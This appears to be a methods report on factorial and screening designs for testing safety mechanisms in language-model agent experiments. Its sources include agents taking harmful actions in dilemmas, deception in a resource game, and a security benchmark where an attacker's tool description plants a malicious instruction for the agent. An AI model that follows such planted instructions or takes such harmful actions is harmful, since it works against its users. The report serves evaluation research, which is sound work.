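The direction of an effect can depend on the starting setup. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, put agents in dilemmas and measured how often they ended by taking a harmful action. In a starting setup with high stakes and an explicit goal, the rate was 70.3%. Telling agents to reason as utilitarians raised it by 28.4 percentage points, and lowering the stakes raised it by 17.9. In a second set of experiments with a different starting setup, the same two changes lowered the rate by 22.9 and 11.3 points, respectively. Each set changed one factor at a time,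 so neither can show which feature of the setup reversed the effects. A factorial design that crossed the utilitarian instruction and the stakes with the features that differed between the setups would show which one did.

### Three mechanisms and 64 runs

Crossing factors also makes better use of the runs. Suppose a team has three mechanisms, each either on or off, and can afford 64 runs. Single runs in the same cell vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between the means of two groups with n runs each has a standard error of

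4 × √(1/n + 1/n)

A factorial design has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells with 8 runs each. To estimate the main effect of A, the team compares all 32 runs with A on against all 32 with A off:

4 × √(1/32 + 1/32) = 1.0

The same 64 runs, divided differently, give the main effects of B and C with the same precision.

One-at-a-time testing needs four conditions (no mechanisms, A alone, B alone and C alone) with 16 runs each. Each comparison uses only two of these conditions:

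4 × √(1/16 + 1/16) = 1.41

To bring this down to 1.0, the team would need 32 runs in each condition, or 128 in total. Giving the shared control condition 45 runs and each mechanism 25 would lower the required total to 120.

The two designs estimate the same effect only if the mechanisms' effects are additive. If the team wants the effect of A with B and C off, the factorial design has only 8 runs with A on and 8 with A off. The standard error is then 2.0, which is larger than in one-at-a-time testing. The standard error of an interaction between two mechanisms is also 2.0, because it is calculated from four group means of 16 runs each. Interactions therefore take more runs to detect than main effects of the same size.

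When language-model agents are expensive to run, a team may be able to afford only one run per cell. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) crossed communication features, such as deception and memory of reputations, with six starting levels of a shared resource, and ran each of the 96 combinations once. Averages over many cells can still reveal large main effects in such a design. But without repeated runs, researchers can't tell whether a surprising result in one cell reflects a high-order interaction or chance.

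Each extra two-level factor doubles the number of cells, so ten factors would need 1,024. Researchers testing many mechanisms usually run a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) did this with four components.

### The missing cell in SWARM

Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that the rules in SWARM's strict-governance scenario cut welfare by 40.2% without making the system safer. But that scenario differs from the ungoverned baseline in its agents and payoffs too. Arranged as a factorial design, the comparison has two empty cells:

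| Toxicity | Levers off | Strict levers on |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agents and payoffs | 0.300 | not reported |
| Strict scenario's agents and payoffs | not reported | 0.300 |

The published figures lie on the diagonal, so the levers change together with everything else, which statisticians call *confounding*. Isolating the effect of governance requires the cell with the strict scenario's agents and payoffs but every lever off. If toxicity in that cell were 0.34, the levers would have lowered it by 0.04, but if it were 0.28, they would have raised it by 0.02. The welfare comparison is also confounded, and it compares a total for seven agents with a total for five.

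SWARM's sweeps give a rough idea of what the missing cell might contain. Four of them start from the strict scenario and vary one lever each, so they show each lever's effect with the other three at their strict settings.

| Lever | Change | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | 0 to 0.10 | +0.0060 | −27.65 |
| Random audit | 0 to 0.25 | +0.0011 | −3.39 |
| Reputation decay | 1.0 to 0.85 | +0.0074 | −9.22 |
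| Circuit breaker | 0.80 to 0.35 | −0.0269 | −38.49 |
| Sum | | −0.0124 | −78.75 |

These differences are calculated here from the published tables. If they are additive, and a breaker threshold of 0.80 has the same effect as no breaker, toxicity with all levers off would be about 0.312. The package would then have lowered toxicity slightly, because the circuit breaker reduced it by more than the tax and the decay raised it. Welfare would have fallen 42%, from about 187 to 108.50, so the published estimate of the welfare loss may be close to right by luck. But these figures depend on additivity, which can't be tested by varying one lever at a time. Filling in the missing cell, with all levers off, would take five more runs on a laptop.

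Crossing all four levers, each at a loose and a strict setting, would take 16 cells and 80 runs with the same five seeds, compared with 95 runs for the 19 distinct settings in the four sweeps. However, the sweeps show the shape of each lever's effect. Toxicity was 0.3347 with the breaker at 0.20, 0.2996 at 0.35 and 0.3327 at 0.50. A factorial design that tried only 0.20 and 0.80 would have missed the dip and made the stricter breaker look slightly harmful. A short sweep is therefore a good way to choose the levels before crossing the factors.

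### Five rules, 228 contexts and seven models

In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) fully crossed the factors in a safety experiment with language-model agents. Three agents start with 12 units of resources between them and have up to three rounds to contribute enough to a common fund. If the fund is short after a round, one of five rules determines who, if anyone, is eliminated. One rule eliminates nobody until the end. The other four eliminate a random agent, an agent chosen by vote, the poorest agent or the richest agent. If the fund is still short at the end, all the survivors are eliminated.

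Chen combined 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 funding targets to get 228 contexts. Each of seven models played every context under every rule, usually four to six times, for 33,924 games in total. From one rule to the next, only the clause stating the rule changed in the prompt. The table gives the average share of agents eliminated, and the last row is this report's own calculation.

| Model | Nobody until the end | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
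|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Flash-Lite (Gemini 2.5) | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
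| Average | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Changing only the rule moved the share eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. The interaction between rule and model was also large. With Gemini 3 Pro, eliminating the poorest agent was 0.39 worse than eliminating the richest, but with Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 0.23 better. Averaged over the models, it was only about 0.03 worse, so a study that reported only the average would have missed a difference that was significant in every model. Testing only one model would have shown a clear difference between the rules, but the rule that did better might do worse with another model.

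The contexts vary greatly in difficulty, from a target of 1, which is easy to reach, to a target of 12, which takes everything the agents have. Because Chen tested every rule in the same contexts, he could subtract one rule's result from another's within each context, which removes differences in difficulty. Resampling the 228 contexts then gave confidence intervals. For Gemini 3 Pro, the 95% interval for the 0.39 difference was 0.35 to 0.42. These averages give every context equal weight, so they don't predict losses in a deployment where some contexts are much more common than others.

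A follow-up experiment tested whether it matters that the rule names its victim. GPT-5.1 played 17 contexts with the sentence naming the poorest agent either present or deleted, while the rule itself stayed the same. Chen ran both versions with one round and with three. These four conditions form a 2×2 design, with the following shares of games in which a poorest agent was eliminated:

| | One round | Three rounds |
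|---|---|---|
| Victim not named | 22% | 65% |
| Victim named | 81% | 87% |

Naming the victim added 59 points in one round but only 22 over three rounds, an interaction of −37 points (calculated here). With several rounds, agents could work out the hidden rule by watching who was eliminated. A one-round experiment would therefore have greatly overstated how well anonymity protects the poorest agent. Chen chose GPT-5.1 because it had the highest losses under this rule, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

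### Blocks and run order

Chen's contexts are *blocks*, groups of runs that share some source of variation the researcher wants to remove. A block can be a task, a day or a server. Each block contains every condition, and the analysis compares conditions within it. *YouRA* (2026), which tested an AI research agent, used 30 blocks, one for each combination of three models and ten tasks. Removing any one of four components significantly lowered the agent's score across these blocks, but the study could not establish which component mattered most because no two of the four drops in score differed significantly.

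Blocking by time is useful when the system may change during the experiment. Developers can update a hosted language model at any time, and a busy server may cause more timeouts. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) ran its experiments between 27 May and 30 June 2026, and warns that later updates could change the models' behaviour. It checked the model's name in each response, but a name doesn't always identify a fixed version. One model's address ended in "latest", a label the provider can move to a newer model.

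Suppose a team runs every cell without audits in the first week and every cell with audits in the second. If the provider updates the model in between, the apparent effect of auditing includes the effect of the update. Running the cells in random order prevents this bias, although the update still adds noise.

Blocks can remove much of that noise too. In the example with 64 runs, the team could run each of the eight cells once a day for eight days, in a new random order each day. Suppose that conditions shift from day to day with a standard deviation of 3, on top of the run-to-run standard deviation of 4. If the team ignores the days and randomizes over the whole period, single runs vary by √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the standard error of a main effect is about 1.25. With daily blocks, each day's shift affects all eight cells equally and cancels, so the standard error falls to 1.0. Without the blocks,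 the team would need about 100 runs for the same precision.

The random order within each day still matters, because a server might slow down every afternoon. A scripted simulator like SWARM doesn't need a random order, as long as the software version stays the same.

Of Chen's seven models, Gemini 3 Pro played its games between January and April 2026, and the other six played theirs in June and July. This difference in timing doesn't affect comparisons between rules within one model, as long as the games for each rule were spread evenly over that model's period.

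### When one change at a time is enough

The factorial design gains precision by averaging out noise. If noise is very small, there is little to gain, and testing three mechanisms one at a time takes only four runs instead of eight. If the mechanisms' effects also add up, both designs give the same answers. One-at-a-time testing is also the natural choice when a team is considering a single change to a system that will otherwise stay as it is. The baseline should then be that system, with all its existing safeguards.

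Claims that effects are additive need evidence, and a good overall fit can be misleading. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, a model with only main effects explained 91.6% of the variation in scores between combinations. Liu concludes that developers can assess each component independently.

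But tool use alone accounts for 86% of the variation (calculated here from the published table). One reason is that agents without it had no command for submitting an answer, so they scored close to zero. The main effects of the other four components explain about 40% of the remaining variation, and the rest is interactions or noise. For example, structured reasoning raised the bare agent's score from 0.047 to 0.099 but lowered the score of the agent with tools from 0.284 to 0.217.

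Some of these interactions are probably noise, since the full set of combinations was run with only one seed. In that seed, structured reasoning and reflection each hurt an agent with tools but did little damage together. The interaction was 0.126 in that seed and 0.045 in the averages over ten seeds (both figures calculated for this report). An interaction picked from a large table because it stands out is likely to shrink when researchers repeat the experiment.

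Liu also warns that adding components one at a time can miss the best combination. Liu says that on a set of maths problems, this search stops at tool use alone, which scored 0.220, while the best combination scored 0.430. But the published table shows that adding reflection to tool use raised the score to 0.330, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 0.430, so the search would have found the best combination.

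A team that tests one mechanism at a time can check whether the effects are additive by adding one condition with all the mechanisms together. For three mechanisms, this takes five conditions instead of the eight in a full factorial design. The team then compares the sum of the separate effects with the actual combined effect. In Liu's experiment on combining facts, adding the five separate effects gives a predicted score of 0.330 for the full agent, but it scored 0.210 (calculated here). A gap larger than the noise shows that the effects aren't additive, and the team should then cross the factors. A close match is weaker evidence, because positive and negative interactions can cancel out.

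## Screening many factors with few runs

Crossing ten on/off mechanisms gives 1,024 cells, so running five seeds in each takes 5,120 runs. At US$10 a run, the spending limit in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, this would cost $51,200. Most of the money would go toward estimating effects that nobody plans to use, because the 1,024 cell means determine an overall average, 10 main effects, 45 two-factor interactions and 968 interactions among three or more factors.

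*Screening* means running a small fraction of the cells to find the few factors worth studying further. It assumes that only a few factors matter much and that interactions among three or more factors are small. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third common assumption, *strong heredity*, under which two factors can interact only if both have main effects.

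Safety mechanisms can violate these assumptions. A rule that helps in one setting and does equal harm in another has no main effect but a large interaction with the setting. Safeguards that back each other up create interactions among all of them.

### Half of a three-factor design

Suppose a team wants to add a third mechanism, C, to the earlier example with mechanisms A and B, but can still run only four cells. The team codes "on" as +1 and "off" as −1, and sets C to the product of A and B. This design is a *half fraction* because it uses four of the eight possible cells.

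| A | B | C = A × B | Harm if C does nothing | Harm if C removes 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 30 | 27.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 24 | 24 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 22 | 22 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 21 | 18.5 |

The team estimates C's effect by comparing the two cells with C on against the two with C off:

if C does nothing: (30 + 21)/2 − (24 + 22)/2 = +2.5

if C removes 2.5 points: (27.5 + 18.5)/2 − (24 + 22)/2 = 0

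So C appears to add harm when it is useless and to do nothing when it is useful. This happens because C is on exactly when A and B are both on or both off, so comparing runs with C on and C off also measures half of the interaction between A and B (5/2 = 2.5). The design varies the two effects together, so the data show only their sum, a problem called *aliasing*. Running more seeds would reduce the noise in the estimate but not the bias.

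The choice of half matters too. Suppose three safeguards are fully redundant, so that harm is 30 with all of them off and 20 otherwise. All four cells in the table have at least one safeguard on, so harm would be 20 in each and all three safeguards would appear useless. The other half, with C = −A × B, includes the cell with all safeguards off. There, each safeguard appears to remove 5 points. A team that suspects redundancy should choose a fraction that includes the cell with all safeguards off.

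Aliasing can also happen by accident. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives a four-run example in which the hotter runs always have less catalyst, so nobody can tell which of the two changed the yield. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), which compared four agents that help people with optimization problems, has similar aliasing. The first agent wrote Python code without a problem-specific prompt, and the second wrote Julia code with one, so any difference between them could come from the prompt or the programming language. A planned fraction also aliases effects, but the team knows which ones before it starts.

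### Resolution

Multiplying the codes shows which effects a fraction aliases. In the table above, A × B × C = +1 in every row. Any code multiplied by itself is +1, so multiplying both sides of the equation by A gives B × C = A. The main effect of A is therefore aliased with the interaction between B and C.

A design's *resolution* is the number of factors in the shortest product that stays constant, written as a Roman numeral. The half fraction above has resolution III.

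| Resolution | Main effects are aliased with | Two-factor interactions are aliased with | Runs for ten factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Two-factor interactions | Main effects | 16 |
| IV | Three-factor interactions | Each other | 32 |
| V | Four-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions | 128 |

These are the lowest-order aliases, and the run counts are for standard fractions with one run per cell. Resolution III is risky for safety mechanisms because overlap between two safeguards can look like the effect of a third. Resolution IV prevents this, and resolution V also shows which pairs overlap. Less regular designs can sometimes separate the same effects with fewer runs. For eight factors, Lejeune Herman and colleagues report that a resolution V fraction needs 64 runs, while a design optimized by computer search needs 37.

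### Four components of a coding agent

With four factors, setting D = A × B × C gives a resolution IV design in eight cells. The product of all four codes is always +1, so every cell has an even number of factors on. Each main effect is aliased with the interaction of the other three factors, and the two-factor interactions form three pairs:

AB = CD, AC = BD, AD = BC

A textbook appendix, *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs*, lists the same pairs. It also shows that adding a fifth factor to the same eight runs would lower the resolution to III and confound every main effect with at least one two-factor interaction.

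*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* used this design to test four additions to an agent that writes input files for scientific simulators. Retrieval lets the agent search the documentation by meaning, and memory puts a short cheat sheet in its instructions. A validator lets the agent check its files at any time, while a stop check runs automatically and makes the agent continue if the files are invalid. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the files match a reference. The researchers ran each cell three times on GEOS, a simulator of underground rock and fluids, and once on OpenFOAM, a simulator of fluid flow.

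| Component | Main effect on GEOS (17 tasks) | Main effect on OpenFOAM (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | −0.037 | +0.005 |
| Stop check | −0.008 | +0.168 |
| Validator | +0.011 | +0.007 |
| Memory | +0.008 | −0.007 |

On GEOS, only retrieval clearly had an effect, and it lowered the score. The standard error of each effect is about 0.009, so the 95% interval for the stop check runs from −0.027 to +0.012 (calculated here from the published standard deviations). The agent without any additions already scored 0.910 on these tasks, which left little room for improvement. A team that tested only on GEOS might have dropped the stop check, which had by far the largest effect on OpenFOAM. The four OpenFOAM cells with the stop check scored 0.835 to 0.870, and the four without it scored 0.681 to 0.697.

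The stop check and the validator run the same test on the files, so they probably overlap. In this design, their interaction is aliased with the interaction between retrieval and memory. The combined estimate is only 0.002 (calculated here), but the two interactions could either both be small or cancel out.

The study added three cells to the GEOS experiment. Two used instructions that a coding agent had rewritten after studying earlier attempts. The third combined the stop check, the validator and memory, which the study describes as the best combination predicted by the main effects. But the stop check's main effect was slightly negative, so the published effects predict a higher score for the same combination without it, which was already one of the original eight cells. From these effects, we calculate a predicted score of 0.923 for the third cell. It scored 0.911, a difference small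 enough to be noise.

A third experiment, on the molecular simulator LAMMPS, used six cells that did not form a planned fraction. The study reports that memory had the largest effect with a DeepSeek model, at +2.13 on a ten-point scale. But every cell except the one with no additions had memory and at least one other component, so the +2.13 includes the benefit of the other components. A regression that assumes additive effects gives about +1.2 each for memory and retrieval (calculated here from the published scores).

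The eight GEOS cells took 24 runs, enough to run all 16 combinations once and half of them again. Stat-Ease's *Regular Two-Level Factorial Designs*, a guide to experimental-design software, advises against replicating a fractional design. Running a half fraction twice takes as many runs as running the full design once. Both estimate main effects with the same precision, but the full design has no aliasing. With the full design run only once, however, the team has to estimate the noise from the high-order interactions or repeat a few cells.

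### Plackett–Burman designs and fold-over

Several other designs reduce the number of runs further or can detect curvature.

| Design | Runs for ten factors | What it can estimate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Burman | 12 | Main effects | Each interaction distorts many main effects |
| Folded Plackett–Burman | 24 | Main effects, clear of two-factor interactions | Interactions remain tangled with each other |
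| Supersaturated | 10 or fewer | A shortlist of probably large effects | Real effects often go undetected |
| Definitive screening | 21 | Main effects and curvature | Weak curvature is easy to miss |
| Morris's elementary effects | 11 per path, often 110 in total | A ranking of numeric settings | Noise makes inert settings look active |

A Plackett–Burman design fits up to N − 1 factors into N runs, where N is a multiple of four. JMP's *Plackett-Burman Designs* notes that these designs add sizes of 20, 24 and 28 runs between the standard fractional factorial designs of 16 and 32 runs. Almost all Plackett–Burman designs have resolution III.

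Chang and Li (2026), in *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications*, print the 12-run design for 11 factors. Aliasing in this design is partial, and each two-factor interaction shifts the estimated main effects of the other nine factors by a third as much as full aliasing would. If A and B have the 5-point interaction from the example, each of those nine estimates is off by 0.83 points rather than the full 2.5, some upwards and some downwards (calculated here). Errors from several interactions can still add up.

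A *fold-over* removes this error by repeating every run with all the codes reversed. Reversing A and B leaves their product unchanged, while C changes sign, so the interaction distorts C's estimate in opposite directions in the two halves. In the three-factor example, the useless C appears to add 2.5 points in the original half and remove 2.5 in the reversed half, which averages to 0. The useful C appears to remove 0 points in the original half and 5 in the reversed half, which averages to the correct 2.5.

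These designs typically switch on about half the mechanisms at once, which isn't always possible. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, study screening when each run can include only a fixed number of components. One of their examples is a prompt for a language model, where too many instructions can lower accuracy. Their designs use every component about equally often and pair components as evenly as possible. For example, a team can test seven components three at a time in seven runs, with each component in three runs and each pair together once. But if every run has exactly three components, the results show only which components work better than others. The team also needs runs with no components to find out whether any of them helps.

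### More factors than runs

A *supersaturated* design has too few runs to estimate every main effect, even if no factors interact. The analyst has to assume that most effects are zero and look for a small set that explains the results. A common tool is the lasso, a regression that shrinks the estimates of weak effects to exactly zero.

*Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (Han, Mylona and colleagues, 2026) screens factors in rounds. After each round, the method keeps the factors with the strongest estimates, drops the weakest and tests the rest again. In one simulated example, 5 of 80 factors mattered. The first 40 runs identified two of them and eliminated 64 inactive factors. Another 7 runs found two more, and 2 final runs found the last one.

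Results were less impressive on average. Across problems with 40 to 200 factors, the sequential method missed 9% to 21% of the active factors when main effects were strong and 37% to 50% when they were weak. Applying the lasso once to the same number of runs missed fewer, 1% to 5% with strong effects and 21% to 31% with weak ones. But it kept many more inactive factors. With 80 factors and strong effects, it kept about 15 of the 75 inactive ones, while the sequential method kept fewer than 2 (calculated here from the published error rates). A team looking for safety mechanisms may prefer the lasso's longer list if it can test everything on it.

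The single-step lasso used cross-validation to choose how many factors to keep, repeatedly holding back some runs and predicting them from the others. Researchers had warned against using cross-validation on small designed experiments. Weese, Smucker and Edwards (2025) found in *The Use of Cross-Validation in the Analysis of Designed Experiments* that holding back one run at a time is often useful, while holding back larger groups gives uneven results.

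Lejeune Herman and colleagues go further and choose each run based on all the earlier results. They train a neural network on simulated experiments to pick the next combination, then calculate the probability that each factor is active. Their main measure is the F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds every active factor and flags no others. With 15 factors and 8 runs, the adaptive method scored 0.45, more than any alternative. With 10 or more runs, it was no better than a well-chosen fixed design. With 26 factors and 16 runs, it scored 0.49, compared with 0.45 for the fixed design. In that test, 30% of the factors the adaptive method flagged were inactive.

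These simulations satisfied the method's assumptions, including strong heredity, so real systems may be harder to screen. Adaptive screening is mainly worthwhile when each run takes so much compute that a team can't do even one per factor. Scripted simulators like SWARM need little enough compute that a team can use a fixed design.

### When two levels miss the effect

Every two-level design assumes that the outcome changes steadily between the two levels. The dip that Aiersilan and Savitt found in SWARM's circuit-breaker sweep breaks this assumption:

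| Breaker threshold | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.3347 | 0.2996 | 0.3327 | 0.3265 | 0.3265 |

Toxicity at the midpoint is 0.034 lower than the average of its values at thresholds of 0.20 and 0.50, but a study that tried only those two thresholds would miss this. It would find a difference of −0.002 between them, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to +0.011 (calculated here, treating the two sets of runs as independent). Because this interval rules out a change of 0.02 in either direction, the study could claim that the threshold makes no practical difference. Toxicity may be higher at the two ends because a threshold of 0.20 also freezes fairly harmless agents, while 0.50 lets too many harmful ones continue.

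*Centre points* are extra runs with every numeric factor halfway between its two levels. If effects are linear, the average at the centre equals the average over the other cells of the design. For thresholds of 0.20 and 0.50, the gap between these two averages is 0.034, nearly six standard errors (calculated here), so five centre runs would have revealed the curvature.

However, centre points move all the numeric factors at once, so they don't show which one causes the curvature, and opposite curves can cancel out. On/off mechanisms have no midpoint, so the team has to repeat the centre runs with these mechanisms on and off. Centre runs can also miss the dip if it lies away from the midpoint. With levels of 0.20 and 0.80, they would have shown no curvature, because toxicity at the midpoint of 0.50 is only 0.002 above its average at those two levels.

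*Definitive screening designs*, which Jones and Nachtsheim introduced in 2011, give each numeric factor three levels and need about two runs per factor, plus one. Most of the runs form mirror-image pairs, as in a fold-over, so two-factor interactions don't distort the main effects. The design can also show which factor has a curved effect. But in the 21-run version each factor is at its middle level in only three runs, so estimates of curvature are imprecise. The design can't separate curved effects from interactions if there are many of them. It would also miss SWARM's dip if the levels were 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80.

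Morris's method of *elementary effects*, from 1991, explores numeric settings more widely. It starts from a random combination and changes one setting at a time until every setting has moved once. For ten settings, this path takes 11 runs. Each step gives one elementary effect:

(outcome after the step − outcome before it) ÷ size of the step

The researcher repeats this from perhaps ten starting points. A setting is probably important if the average size of its effects, ignoring signs, is large. If its effects vary a lot between starting points, the setting either has a curved effect or interacts with others, but the method doesn't show which.

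The method was designed for models that always give the same output for the same settings. In a simulator with random variation, even a setting that does nothing appears to have an effect, because the method ignores signs and so positive and negative noise don't cancel out. Single runs of SWARM's strict-governance cell vary with a standard deviation of 0.0117, so two independent runs that differ only in such a setting will give results 0.013 apart on average (calculated here). The team can judge which settings matter by comparing them with a dummy setting that the simulator ignores.

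### From the screen to a follow-up

A screen should lead to a second experiment, and the team should plan both together:

1. Choose the levels with a short sweep of the most important numeric settings, and check that each mechanism can act at all.
2. List the aliases and mark the interactions that seem likely, such as those between overlapping safeguards. If a likely interaction is aliased with a main effect, use a larger fraction or a fold-over.
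3. Decide in advance which factors to keep. A good rule is to keep every factor whose interval still includes an effect large enough to matter, since an unnecessary factor costs only some extra runs.
4. Cross the remaining factors fully, using fresh seeds. The factors that pass a screen are partly those with lucky draws, so reusing the seeds would count the same luck twice.
5. Fix the dropped factors at the values that the real system will use, and state those values in the report.

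A follow-up experiment can reveal an effect that the screening experiment missed. Chang and Li describe a study of drug nanoparticles that tested eight factors in a 12-run Plackett–Burman design. The concentration of a stabilizer had no significant effect on the share of the drug that the particles captured, but the researchers kept this factor because it affected particle size. In the three-factor full factorial that followed, it did affect the share captured. If they had measured only the share captured in the screening experiment, they might have dropped the factor.

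A factor dropped after screening is not tested again, so a report should never describe it as having no effect. Han and colleagues tested their method on a formula for water flow through a borehole, mixing its 8 real inputs with 72 dummy inputs. Three of the real inputs have weak effects, and the method selected them 1.5% of the time, about as often as it selected the dummies. For the stop check on GEOS, an accurate report would say that its estimated effect in the screen was −0.008, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to +0.012, and that the team did not test it further.

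## What a seed fixes, and how to use seeds to compare conditions

Using fresh seeds in a follow-up experiment keeps the screen's lucky draws from carrying over, but a seed controls only the random numbers that a program draws from its own generator. Those numbers are the only source of randomness in SWARM's main experiments, but in a town of language-model agents like Hyland-Wood and colleagues', the seed doesn't control most of what the agents write.

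### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What differs between runs | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| World generation | Populations, maps, networks | The simulator's seed |
| Agent order | Who acts first in a round | The simulator's seed, if the order comes from its generator |
| Token sampling | Which words the model picks | A sampling seed, if the model's server accepts one |
| Server | Tiny rounding differences from batching, hardware or software | No seed |
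| Tool order | Where each tool appears in the prompt | Often a sorting rule or the programming language's hash seed |
| Judge model | The verdict on the same transcript | The judge's own sampling and the order of its evidence |
| Training | Starting weights and order of the data | The training seed, but only in part |

Batching means that a server processes several users' requests together. The grouping can change how the computation rounds numbers, which occasionally changes one word and then everything the model writes after it.

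A single seed can control several of these sources. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how opinions converge in groups of language-model agents, each seed determines the agents' dispositions, opening opinions, speaking order and token sampling, and some of the networks that connect them. By contrast, the main runs of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) passed no seed to the software that served the model. When a paper reports "three seeds", readers need to know which sources those seeds control.

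*ERRAND* (2026), a study of how agents maintain their memory, could fix the simulated world with a seed but not the sampling on its model servers. It therefore bases its claims on differences across several seeds, never on a single run. Each run also records a fingerprint of its code, settings and seed, which shows whether two runs had the same setup.

### Repeatable results from a single world

*MC-EvoBench* (2026) tests whether agents that play Minecraft improve with experience. Its main comparisons use five agent seeds but only one world seed, number 31. The five repeats therefore measure how much results vary when the agent starts in the same place with the same resources nearby. The results may not hold in another world, and *MC-EvoBench* limits its conclusions accordingly.

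In an invented example, a mechanism's effect varies with a standard deviation of 4 points between worlds and 2 points between agent seeds in the same world. Twenty comparisons in one world estimate the effect in that world with a standard error of 2/√20 = 0.45, but that effect is typically about 4 points away from the average over all worlds. Twenty comparisons in twenty different worlds estimate the average itself, with a standard error of √(4² + 2²)/√20 = 1.0. Despite its larger standard error, the second estimate is a much better guide to what the mechanism does in general.

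### Repeats at temperature zero

A language model's temperature controls how randomly it picks each word. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) ran groups of eight identical agents, and in one condition of a resource allocation task, three runs at temperature zero gave exactly the same responses. These runs amount to one observation, and more identical runs would add no information. The standard deviation across them is zero, so a confidence interval would have no width.

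Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested coding agents ten times per setup on a set of software-repair tasks, and success rates varied between runs even at temperature zero. A team therefore has to check whether its repeats differ.

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, plan such a check for an experiment with 200 agents that write their own economic rules. They plan to run ten seeds per cell at a temperature of 0.1. They will add seeds if the effective number of runs, judged by the number of distinct outcomes, falls below 80% of the nominal number.

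Counting distinct outcomes works badly when an outcome has few possible values. Ten independent runs that each end in success or failure can produce at most two distinct outcomes, so they would always fail the check. Comparing complete transcripts avoids this problem, although two transcripts may differ only in a trivial phrase. Adding seeds helps only if the seed changes something that affects the run. If it controls only token sampling and the temperature is near zero, new seeds will mostly produce copies of earlier runs, and the team should vary the world or the agents instead.

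### A hash seed that changed security results

In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) measured how much irrelevant details of a run affect a security test. They used Agent Security Bench, which gives an agent a task, two harmless tools and an attacker's tool whose description contains a malicious instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool. They tested seven open-weight models on 400 cases at temperature zero, on a server that handled one request at a time. Repeating a run on the same server reproduced every verdict.

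They then changed only the hash seed of Python, the language the benchmark runs in. Python normally draws a new hash seed each time it starts, and the seed has nothing to do with the agent or the attack. For Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 14.2% of verdicts differed between two hash seeds, and the largest difference was 17.0%. The other models averaged between 2.3% and 9.5%. Llama's overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points across five seeds, because most of the changes cancelled out. Reporting only the overall rate would have hidden most of this instability.

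The cause was the order of the tools. The benchmark collects their names in a Python set, whose order depends on the hash seed, so the seed determines where the attacker's tool appears in the list. No verdict changed in the 5,439 comparisons where both seeds produced the same order, but 1,313 changed in the 15,331 where the order differed.

Sorting the tools by name would make their order repeatable, but it would usually put the attackers' tools first, because computers usually sort capitals first and only the attackers' tools have names that start with a capital letter. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 48.2% of cases with the tools in sorted order and 29.5% in reverse order. Llama and Mistral-Nemo-12B looked equally vulnerable in reverse order, but their attack success rates differed by 12.6 percentage points in sorted order.

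Judge models can be just as sensitive. Bounite and Iklassov asked seven of them whether to allow 98 actions that agents had proposed. Reordering the evidence changed between 17% and 91% of the decisions for six judges, and 7% for the seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Repeating the evidence in the same order changed at most 4 decisions per judge. A simulation that uses a language model to score its outcomes should therefore vary the order of the evidence as well as repeat the judgement.

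### Is the effect larger than the instability?

Bounite and Iklassov's framework, TARE (Testing Attribution of Reported Effects), includes a test for whether such details could explain a defence's apparent effect. The researcher runs the agent under two hash seeds without the defence and under two with it, then adds the shares of verdicts that changed:

margin = share changed without the defence + share changed with it

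TARE attributes the effect to the defence only if the difference in attack success exceeds the margin at both seeds. With 400 cases, each changed verdict moves the success rate by 1/400. So if the effect is larger than the margin, another seed that changed the same number of verdicts could not reverse the effect, even if every change reduced it.

The test covered three defences that only alter the prompt. One wraps the task in a warning, one repeats the task after every tool result, and one puts markers around it.

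| Model | Defence | Effect at each seed (points) | Margin | Attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Warning | −23.0, −21.2 | 20.2 | Yes |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Warning | −26.2, −25.1 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | Markers | +18.0, +20.5 | 8.0 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Repeated task | −4.5, −1.8 | 25.8 | No |
| Qwen3-32B | Repeated task | −18.5, −16.0 | 21.0 | No |

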